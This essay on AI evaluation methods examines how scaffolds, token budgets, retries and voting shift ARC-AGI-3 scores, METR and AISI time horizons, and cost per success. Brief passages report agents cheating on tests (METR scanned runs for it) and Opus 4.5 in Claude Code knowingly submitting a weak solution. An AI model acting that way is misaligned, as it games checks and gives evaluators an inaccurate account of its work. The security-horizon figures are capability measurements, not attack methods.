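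All the necessary scores exist for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. It scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one, and its successor scored 70.3% in the standard setup. The adapted setup therefore added 37.2 points and the next generation added 7.6, so the setup was worth 4.9 generations, or 19 if the gains are measured in log-odds. ARC Prize's *Results* page gives the adapted score as 99.95%, which raises the log-odds figure to 21, and a score of 100% would make it infinite.

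The standard score also varies widely with the reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra gained 36 points from the adapted setup at its highest reasoning setting and about 80 at its low setting. The adapted scores were all between 96.7% and 99.9%, so nearly all of this difference comes from the standard scores. A generation equivalent for the adapted setup therefore has to specify the reasoning setting as well as the later model.

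Some progress is easier to see in action counts than in scores. ARC Prize compared the models with a human baseline, the median number of actions among people who completed each level. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than that baseline. GPT-6.2 Astra used 64.1% fewer on the 25 public games, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the two figures cover comparable levels, GPT-6.2 Astra needed about a quarter fewer actions than GPT-6 Astra, while its best score rose by only 0.05 points.

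## Claude Code and Codex: the effect of a scaffold on time horizon

Unlike a score on ARC-AGI-3, which can't exceed 100%, a time horizon has no fixed maximum, because it is a length of time and testers can add longer tasks as agents improve. A scaffold's effect can therefore be reported as a time-horizon multiplier, which is the horizon with the new scaffold divided by the horizon with the old one. In February 2026 METR compared horizons this way for Claude Code and Codex, scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI built for programming with their own models, and could not distinguish either multiplier from 1.

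### From success rates to hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, and by January 2026 METR had 228. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script to convert data between formats takes 56 minutes. Writing custom code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours.

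The original paper based its human times on more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by skilled professionals who were new to the project they worked on. An "hour" is therefore an hour for a new hire or a freelancer. On a small set of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. Nguyen and Fithian note in their reanalysis that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

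An agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. METR (2026) gives the formula in a March note on its modelling choices:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the human time for a task, p is the agent's chance of success, and σ is the same S-shaped curve the Epoch Capabilities Index uses. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the agent's results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

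Written in terms of odds, the formula is p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. If β is 1, an agent with a horizon of 60 minutes has 4 to 1 odds of completing a 15-minute task, which is an 80% chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to this, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. For any β, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks whose length is close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

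To compute the confidence interval, METR resamples families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. This improves on its 2024 study of GPT-4, in which it resampled only individual tasks.

Suppose a scaffold raises the log-odds of success by the same amount, g, at every task length. It then multiplies the time horizon by e^(g/β), where β is the rate at which the log-odds fall as the natural log of task length increases. If β is 1, doubling the odds doubles the horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. Doubling its odds would therefore multiply its horizon by 3.2.

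A scaffold may instead help mainly on short tasks, and then the multiplier can fall below 1 even though the scaffold helps. METR tested a similar case by changing Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes and fitting the curve again. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, a multiplier of 0.75, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The 50% horizon fell because a few failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve shallow, and a shallow curve stays above 50% for longer.

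One remedy is to give every agent the same slope. Extra successes can then only raise the horizon, and the multiplier is the same at 50% and at 80%. In METR's checks, this version predicted results on task families left out of the fit better than any alternative METR tried. Anyone who uses the usual fit, which gives each agent its own slope, should report a scaffold's multiplier at both success rates.

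### The half-life model

A simpler curve gives the multiplier a more direct meaning. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Success then declines with task length as a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

p = (1/2)^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggests this is because a long task is a series of smaller ones, and failing any of them means failing the whole task.

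Solving for the horizon gives h = t × ln 0.5/ln p. If an enhancement changes the success rate on tasks of one length, t cancels out, and the horizon is multiplied by ln(old rate)/ln(new rate). Raising success from 90% to 95% gives a multiplier of ln 0.90/ln 0.95 = 2.05. The agent now fails about half as often per minute, so it can handle tasks about twice as long. Raising success from 50% to 55% is also a gain of five points, but it lengthens the horizon by only 16%.

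Ord compared his curve with METR's for six agents by eye, without a formal test. His curve fit some agents better and others worse, and was about as good overall, though it has one adjustable parameter instead of two. His model predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which he considered within the margin of error.

The human results fitted a constant failure rate less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would leave them with about 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. People may be better than agents at recovering from mistakes, but Ord pointed out that averaging over people of different ability would also produce a slower decline.

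In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a new analysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve. The curve's second parameter, k, lets the failure rate change during a task. A k of 1 means a constant rate, and a k below 1 means that failure becomes less likely as the task goes on. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, and for people it was about 0.37.

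With a Weibull curve, the multiplier is the half-life figure raised to the power 1/k. The rule of thumb that going from 90% to 95% doubles the horizon then gives too low a figure:

| Success on tasks of one length | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 1.16 | 1.28 | 1.22 |
| 90% to 95% | 2.05 | 3.32 | 2.11 |
| 98% to 99% | 2.01 | 3.20 | 2.02 |

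The data don't show which curve is right. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. The curves differ most on very short and very long tasks. At a 99% success rate, the Weibull curve gives a time horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's.

### METR's comparison of the scaffolds

METR takes most of its measurements with two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is the simple loop of actions and results that did poorly with GPT-4 in 2024. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice before every step, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. The agent carries out only the best one. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code is also a loop, but the main agent can start other agents to search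 the code or plan the next steps. Both products have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

METR already had time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. It then measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so METR was comparing each product with the stronger of its own two scaffolds for that model.

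METR gave both scaffolds in each pair the same token budget, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. It modified Claude Code and Codex slightly so that the agent could see how many tokens it had left and would retry requests that timed out. Then it calculated how each agent would have scored if its runs had ended earlier. The results for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens, so METR measured that time horizon again with 32 million and found that it barely changed.

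METR also checked whether technical faults had lowered the products' scores. It looked for tasks on which the products did much worse than its own scaffolds and read the records of those runs. In some cases the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and METR corrected the scores. It also used a language model to scan all the runs for cheating and reviewed the flagged ones by hand. METR looked for faults mainly in the products' bad results, so any bias this introduced was probably in their favour.

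To compare the time horizons, METR resampled the data many times and counted how often each product had the longer horizon. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe, but a conventional test would require less than 2.5% to conclude that Codex was worse.

### How large a difference the test could miss

When the intervals are wide, a tie between two scaffolds is weak evidence that they are equally good. In January, METR (2026) estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes (95% interval 170 to 729) and GPT-5's at 214 minutes (117 to 480). Each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of about two.

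These intervals give a rough estimate of the uncertainty in the multipliers. If the errors in the two horizons were independent, a measured multiplier of 1 would have an interval from about 0.36 to 2.8. With a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible for agents that attempted the same tasks, the interval would be about 0.5 to 2. By this estimate, a threefold gain from Claude Code is very unlikely, but METR's test could easily have missed a gain of 50%. Codex won 14.5% of the samples, which suggests a multiplier of 0.6 or 0.7, with an upper limit of around 1.5.

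Comparing agents task by task, as Miller recommends, can detect smaller differences. METR was able to do this when it switched its testing software from its own Vivaria to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. It ran five models on the older set of tasks in both systems. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes in Vivaria to 78 in Inspect, and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0, but the intervals overlapped so much that neither change looked meaningful. When METR compared the scores on each task, both models did significantly better in Vivaria. METR took this as reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including the prompts.

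The same episode also gives a reason not to read much into single ratios. GPT-4o's change amounts to a multiplier of 0.65, but on the larger set of 228 tasks, its horizon was 6 minutes in Vivaria and 5 minutes in Inspect. On that set, o3's horizon was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 minutes in Inspect.

### The objection that people use these products differently

Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into these scaffolds, and many programmers find it hard to believe that the scaffolds are no better than a simple loop. METR's tests don't let a programmer correct a misunderstanding early, stop an agent that keeps repeating the same steps, or prepare the code so the agent can work in it more easily, all of which programmers can do in practice.

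METR replies that the products are built mostly for interactive use, where a person often checks the work, while its own tasks run without human input. It adds that people probably use the products for different tasks from the ones it tests. The run records support the first point. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by reporting to a user who did not exist, for example by offering to save its changes. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution was not very good, and submitted it anyway. A user would probably have told it to try something else.

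So both sides can be right, because the multiplier of about 1 applies to unattended work, while the programmers are describing their experience of working with an agent. Measuring a scaffold's effect on this would require timing people doing the same work with each scaffold, which METR's test did not do.

METR expects that small changes, such as prompts that discourage an agent from giving up early, could moderately improve the products' results. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 from OpenAI, might use the Codex scaffold much better than GPT-5 does, though METR doubts that it would more than double the time horizon. METR also saw no major improvements in its earlier trials of Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, or of Codex for its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

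Scaffolds can still make a difference on other tests. Claude Code did much better than a general scaffold with the same model on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research.

### Few long tasks

The intervals are wide mainly because METR has few long tasks. In January 2026, 31 of its 228 tasks took people 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. As models improve, their horizons move into the range where METR has few tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours.

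A few tasks can change such a horizon substantially. When METR removed the 34 public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. Almost all of the fall came from removing the five RE-Bench tasks, which are machine learning research problems on which this model does especially well. A scaffold that suited those five tasks could therefore show a multiplier well above 1 without helping much on others.

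The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest task times are probably overestimates, since the highest values in noisy data usually are. Correcting for the noise might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that this correction is very uncertain.

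Errors in the human times affect a multiplier, which is the ratio of two horizons, less than they affect the horizons themselves. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, both horizons would double and their ratio would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by between 28% and 47%. If one horizon rose by 28% and the other by 47%, their ratio would change by only about 15%.

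The ratio cannot be calculated when both horizons are longer than the longest tasks. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. If a new scaffold improved such a model, METR could report only that the horizon was at least 16 hours both with and without the scaffold.

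METR's November 2026 update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about a working week and that the horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, a scaffold that doubled the horizon would be worth 3.6 months of progress, and one that multiplied it by 1.5 would be worth about two months.

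Human hours may not remain a practical measure as tasks get longer. The online post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests alternatives, such as having AI systems judge a task's difficulty. It predicts that many of the new measures would not use human hours, and says METR might be able to tell whether AI speeds up research tenfold without knowing whether a model's horizon exceeds 200 hours.

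### Work that the tasks leave out

METR's tasks are mostly software work that a program can score automatically. Kwa and colleagues found that agents do worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment. For the November update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, which calls for judgement, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful.

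Horizons on everyday work may be much shorter than the headline figures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons from inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style estimates for matching models, and found the estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. The estimates were converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. If the ratio is the same with and without a scaffold, the scaffold's multiplier is unaffected. But if the scaffold helps only with tidy, self-contained tasks, its multiplier on METR's tasks will overstate its effect on ordinary work.

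The multiplier also leaves out cost, which matters more on security tasks, where larger token budgets do lengthen the horizon.

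## Larger token budgets in security tests: longer horizons and cost per success

A larger token budget lets the agent work for longer with the same model and scaffold. In early 2026 Lyptus Research, an AI safety research organisation, measured the effect of this on security tasks. GPT-5.3 Codex (an OpenAI model, not the scaffold of the same name) had a 50% time horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens per attempt and 10.5 hours with 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Five times the budget therefore gave a time-horizon multiplier of 10.5/3.1, or about 3.4.

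Lyptus fitted its curves by METR's method. It used 291 tasks, and ten security professionals helped calibrate the human times, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of the study, lists tasks that take people between 5 seconds and 6.8 hours. The 10.5-hour horizon is longer than any of these tasks, so it comes from extending the fitted curve until it falls to 50%. With a slope of 1, a horizon of 3.1 hours implies 31% success on a 6.8-hour task, and a horizon of 10.5 hours implies 61%. The test could measure a rise of that size, but the exact figure of 10.5 hours depends on the slope.

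### A second chance for failed attempts

The same summary attributes the longer horizon to re-running GPT-5.3 Codex's failures at 10 million tokens. The Decoder mentions only the two budgets. If Lyptus did re-run only the failures, the multiplier is too high. The agent failed some tasks at 2 million tokens through bad luck and would have passed them on a second try with the same budget. Tasks it passed through good luck still count as successes because nobody re-ran them.

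If the larger budget made no difference and the agent had a 50% chance of completing each 3.1-hour task, a second try after each failure would raise its success rate to 75%. The horizon would rise to the length at which a single attempt succeeds 29% of the time, because two such attempts give about a 50% chance of at least one success. That length is 2.4 times the original horizon if the slope is 1, and 4.3 times if the slope is 0.6, as Claude Opus 4.6's results on METR's tasks imply. The 4.3-fold increase is more than the entire gain that Lyptus reported.

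That is the worst case, because it assumes that every failure is due to chance. A second try doesn't help on tasks that the agent always fails. If the agent solves a third of the tasks always, a third never and a third half the time, as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks near its horizon, a second try raises success from 50% to 58% and lengthens the horizon by a factor of about 1.4. The budget itself would then account for a factor of roughly 2.4.

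A fairer method is to give every attempt the larger budget and then count how many had already succeeded by 2 million tokens. METR did this in its scaffold tests, and *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which evaluates security agents by cost, describes budget comparisons as most credible when both figures come from the same runs. This method can still make the smaller budget look worse than it is, because an agent told it has 10 million tokens may use its first 2 million less efficiently.

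### From a multiplier to months

A horizon multiplier can be converted into months of progress if the horizon of the best models doubles at a steady rate:

months = doubling time × log₂(multiplier)

A multiplier of 3.4 is 1.76 doublings. Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024 and 9.8 months for models released since 2019, so the larger budget is worth about 10 months of progress at the faster rate or about 17 at the slower one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has estimated the pace on its own security tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates made three months apart and one calculated from METR's software results.

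| Trend | Doubling time | Value of a 3.4-fold multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, models since 2019 | 9.8 months | 17 months |
| AISI, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 14 months |
| Lyptus, models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 10 months |
| AISI, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 8 months |
| METR's software tasks, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7 months |

Only the two Lyptus trends use the same tasks and starting budget as the multiplier, and the values they give for the larger budget differ by 7 months. The choice of period matters more here than the choice of models. When AISI left out one model at a time, its doubling time of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would make the larger budget worth 7 to 9 months.

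The recent trend is the better choice for estimating how soon an ordinary model with 2 million tokens will match GPT-5.3 Codex with 10 million. Even then, 10 months is not a forecast of a date, because GPT-5.3 Codex was above both of Lyptus's trend lines and the trend would first have to reach its 3.1-hour horizon.

Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so the trend would probably be steeper if every model were tested with 10 million tokens. The same multiplier would then be worth fewer months. Lyptus similarly concluded that its results underestimate the actual rate of progress.

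For comparison, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and put Claude Mythos Preview around 7 months ahead of the trend. On Lyptus's recent trend, giving an existing model five times the tokens was worth more than that lead. However, the two figures come from different tests, and second chances may have inflated the gain from extra tokens.

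### What each doubling of the budget adds

AISI also worked with Irregular, a security company, to test much larger budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes runs of up to 50 million tokens on AISI's tasks and up to 1,000 turns on Irregular's, with models released before and during November 2025. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, AISI added a tool that compacts the history of a long run. The results show how many attempts had succeeded by each point in the budget, without starting new runs for larger budgets.

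On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That gain would be as large, in both percentage points and log-odds, as GPT-4's gain from OpenAI's post-training in METR's 2024 study.

Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add about 5.4 points in this example. The first doubling uses 2 million extra tokens per attempt. The doubling from 50 million to 100 million uses 50 million extra tokens for the same 5.4 points, so each point takes 25 times as many. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because success can't exceed 100%.

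About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average success rate did not necessarily rise by 8 points, because a task counts as solved even if the model succeeds in only one of several attempts. AISI and Irregular had enough runs to show that success increases with budget, but too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

More elaborate tests gave similar results. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on attacks against two simulated networks, one requiring 32 steps and the other 7. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

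Extra tokens do not always help this much. METR's results for GPT-4 and for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code levelled off. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model AISI tested stopped improving within the standard budget, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. AISI's explanation is that more computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is late or missing.

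The benefit of a larger budget varies even within security. *Beyond Success Rate* found that success on Cybench, a set of competition challenges, rose with both dollars and tokens. On BOTS v1, a test of defensive work, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some other models, and extra spending brought no meaningful improvement. A budget multiplier measured on offensive tasks therefore may not hold for defensive ones.

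### Why cost per success falls and then rises

Points and horizons can keep rising with the budget long after the extra tokens stop being worth their cost, so Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* recommends also reporting cost per success. A low success rate can be falsely reassuring if the price of another run is the only obstacle to trying again.

AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success at a range of budgets for their difficult challenges, and found that it fell at first and then rose as the budget grew. With a very small budget, nearly every run stops before it can succeed, so testers pay for many attempts and get few successes. A somewhat larger budget lets the promising runs finish. Beyond that, most of the runs still going have made a fatal error, taken a fruitless path or met a problem the model can't solve, and the extra tokens only make those failures more expensive.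 The cost per success starts to rise when each additional success costs more than the average so far.

The figures below are based on a rough curve fitted to AISI's example. They assume that each doubling of the token budget adds 5.4 percentage points to the success rate, which is 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, and that every attempt uses its whole budget.

| Token budget per attempt | Success rate | Tokens spent per success |
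|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 2.8% | 54 million |
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 3 million | 8.1% | 37 million |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 57 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |

Under these assumptions, the budget with the lowest cost per success is always *e*, or about 2.7, times the budget at which successes begin. Here, that lowest-cost budget is just under 3 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens, as Lyptus did, would add 12.5 percentage points to the success rate but make each success about 40% more expensive.

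The real curve probably rises more slowly on the right, because runs stop once they succeed and some agents give up early. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, a run cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few hard ones. Those sums are small, but a test needs many runs. At AISI's average, a hundred tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $10,000.

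AISI suggests that testers can look for the lowest point of the curve to learn the most about capability without overspending. The budget at that point suits someone who wants cheap successes, but it can badly understate what the model can do. In the example above, it would give a success rate of about 8% instead of 30%. It would also miss any task that the model solves only after 10 million tokens, and repeating the short attempts might never reveal that the model can solve it. Testers who want to know the limits of a model's ability have to pay for runs well past that budget.

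### Horizons under a token cap

When AISI estimates time horizons, it caps the budget far lower, at 2.5 million tokens per task. It wants figures that are comparable over time, and without the cap the best models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon.

AISI's main results are 80% horizons. If a model completes almost everything, including the longest tasks, its success rate doesn't fall as tasks get longer, and a horizon of 20 hours fits the data about as well as one of 200. AISI's longest task takes people 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the cap. The upper limits on both models' horizons are therefore very uncertain.

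A token cap affects long tasks most. The Decoder reports that across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's security tasks, the tokens agents needed grew as a power of human working time. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. From a minute to an hour, human time grows 60-fold and tokens about 1,000-fold, which implies an exponent of about 1.7. If the budget were the only limit on an agent, five times the tokens would allow tasks about 2.6 times as long. Lyptus's multiplier of 3.4 is somewhat higher, but these token counts are too rough to show whether second chances inflated it.

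Mythos Preview's results also suggest that models differ widely in how many tokens they need. By the same rule, tasks of 8 hours or more should take tens of millions of tokens, but the model completed all six with at most 2.5 million each. A horizon measured under a token cap therefore partly reflects how many tokens a model needs. A model that needs more might get a much shorter horizon, even if it could solve the same tasks under a higher cap.

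AISI includes the token budget when it states its estimate. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided they are similar to the ones in its tests. GPT-5.3 Codex's two horizons, 3.1 hours and 10.5 hours, should also be reported with their budgets, because they are for the same model at different budgets.

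## Search, voting and self-correction: cost per correct answer

Besides running a single attempt for longer, a model can use extra tokens to make several attempts and choose among them, or to criticise and rewrite its own work. Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) does both. Davidson and colleagues estimated its compute-equivalent gain at more than 10 on HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming problems, and the only scaffold estimate in their summary table is based on LATS. Later measurements cast serious doubt on the HumanEval figure.

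Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, adapted a search method that had worked well in Go and Atari games. Each branch of the tree is a partial attempt at the task, and LATS repeats six steps until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out:

1. *Selection:* follow the tree from its root to the most promising unfinished attempt.
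2. *Expansion:* have the model propose several next actions from there, and carry them out.
3. *Evaluation:* have the model score each result, taking into account feedback such as failed tests.
4. *Simulation:* continue the best branch until the attempt is finished.
5. *Backpropagation:* update the value of every step on that branch with the outcome.
6. *Reflection:* after a failure, have the model write down what went wrong, and include the note in later attempts.

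The selection step picks the branch with the highest V + w√(ln N′/N), where V is the branch's average value so far, N is the number of visits to it, N′ is the number of visits to its parent, and w is a weight. The second term favours branches the search has rarely visited.

Davidson and colleagues noted that GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. Common estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times GPT-3.5's, so LATS had to be worth more than a tenfold increase in training compute. They also estimated that LATS needed 80 times as much compute per problem, because it tried five branches at each of up to eight levels and called the model twice per branch.

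### Simple baselines on HumanEval

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents That Matter*, ran LATS again, along with two other coding agents. Reflexion has the model reflect on a failed program before it writes another, and LDB debugs the program by following its execution. They compared these agents with three baselines that take very little work to build. All three use the sample tests that come with each problem:

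- *Retry* runs the same model up to five times and stops when a program passes the sample tests.
- *Warming* does the same, but raises the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, from 0 to 0.5 over the five tries.
- *Escalation* starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure, ending with GPT-4.

The accuracies and total costs below are averages over five runs. The last column divides the cost by the number of problems solved.

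| System | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 73.9% | $0.05 | 0.04 cents |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 | 0.2 cents |
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% | $1.93 | 1.3 cents |
| Warming, GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 | 1.6 cents |
| Retry, GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 | 1.7 cents |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 | 2.7 cents |
| LDB, GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 | 4.2 cents |
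| LATS, GPT-3.5 | 80.4% | $9.49 | 7.2 cents |
| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 | 93 cents |

Warming was as accurate as the best agent. LATS with GPT-4 cost 55 times as much as warming and scored slightly lower than GPT-4 alone, although its five runs ranged from 82.3% to 91.5%, so the difference may be noise. Zhou and colleagues had reported 92.7% for LATS. Warming stops early, and GPT-4 solves most of the problems on the first try, so the later tries add only 27% to the cost.

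Kapoor and colleagues got the opposite result from the comparison behind the compute-equivalent gain. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 80.4%, well below the 89.6% of GPT-4 alone, and cost about five times as much. They used newer versions of both models, but GPT-3.5 with LATS still scored lower when they repeated the test with the June 2023 versions, at 77.4% against 86.5%. With those older versions, LATS added 2.2 points to GPT-3.5's score, while switching to GPT-4 added 11.3. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the gain from LATS is 10^(2.2/11.3), or about 1.6. This estimate is rough, but a multiplier "above 10" clearly depended on how well GPT-4 was prompted. Kapoor and colleagues included the sample tests in GPT-4's prompt, which may have helped it.

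"AI Agents That Matter" concludes that researchers should control for cost even when they only want to know which agent designs are good, because anyone can raise accuracy by retrying. It leaves open whether planning and reflection help on programming tasks harder than those in HumanEval.

One-time costs matter too. In a second experiment, on questions that require searching Wikipedia, Kapoor and colleagues looked for prompts that were both accurate and short. With GPT-3.5, the prompts they found cut the running cost by 53% at similar accuracy. The search cost $2.71, compared with 3 cents for the standard method, and the new prompts saved about a fifth of a cent per question, so the search paid for itself after roughly 1,300 questions.

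### From cost per success to the frontier

By cost per success, the best system in the table is GPT-3.5 alone, which leaves 43 of the 164 problems unsolved. More attempts would not necessarily solve them, since a model can fail the same problem every time. The cost-of-pass of Erol and colleagues deals with this by treating each problem separately:

v = C/R

Here C is the expected cost of one attempt and R is its chance of success, with attempts assumed to be independent.

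The frontier cost-of-pass of a problem is the lowest v among the available models, or the human expert's fee if that is lower. Erol and colleagues assume that the expert always succeeds, so the frontier stays finite even when no model can solve the problem. They put the fee at $58 a question for GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test (35 minutes at $100 an hour), and at 2 cents for two-digit addition. They then average the frontier cost-of-pass over all the problems in a dataset.

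They tested each enhancement on six models that were not trained to reason at length, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the small Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated the frontier for the plain models, then applied the enhancement to all six and measured how far the frontier fell. They sampled up to 128 questions per dataset and normally ran each model eight times on each question.

| Enhancement | Addition | GSM8K | BBQ | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
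|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, 3 or 4 votes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Self-refinement | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | 24.9% | 0% | 0% |
| TALE-EP | 1.5% | 66.6% | 24.5% | 50% | 0.2% | 16.6% |

GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME are mathematics tests of increasing difficulty, and BBQ tests for social bias. In self-refinement, the model criticises its answer and rewrites it. In TALE-EP, the model estimates how many tokens a question needs and then answers within that budget. Erol and colleagues concluded that techniques that add a little accuracy but use a lot of extra computation rarely justify their cost.

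### Why voting cannot lower the frontier

Voting often raises accuracy, but it did not lower the cost of a correct answer on any of the six datasets, a result that was almost inevitable under this measure.

Suppose one attempt costs C and succeeds with probability R. A vote over k independent attempts costs kC. The vote can be right only if at least one attempt is right, and the chance of that is at most kR. The cost-of-pass with voting is therefore at least kC/kR = C/R, which is the cost-of-pass of a single attempt. The same holds for any method that runs a fixed number of independent attempts and then picks one, even if it always picks correctly. The only exceptions come from discounts, such as a lower price for reading the same question repeatedly.

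In practice, voting makes each correct answer much more expensive. If a model is right 80% of the time, and gives the same wrong answer whenever it is wrong, a majority vote of three attempts is right 89.6% of the time. At 1 cent an attempt, the cost per correct answer rises from 1.25 cents with a single attempt to 3.35 cents with the vote.

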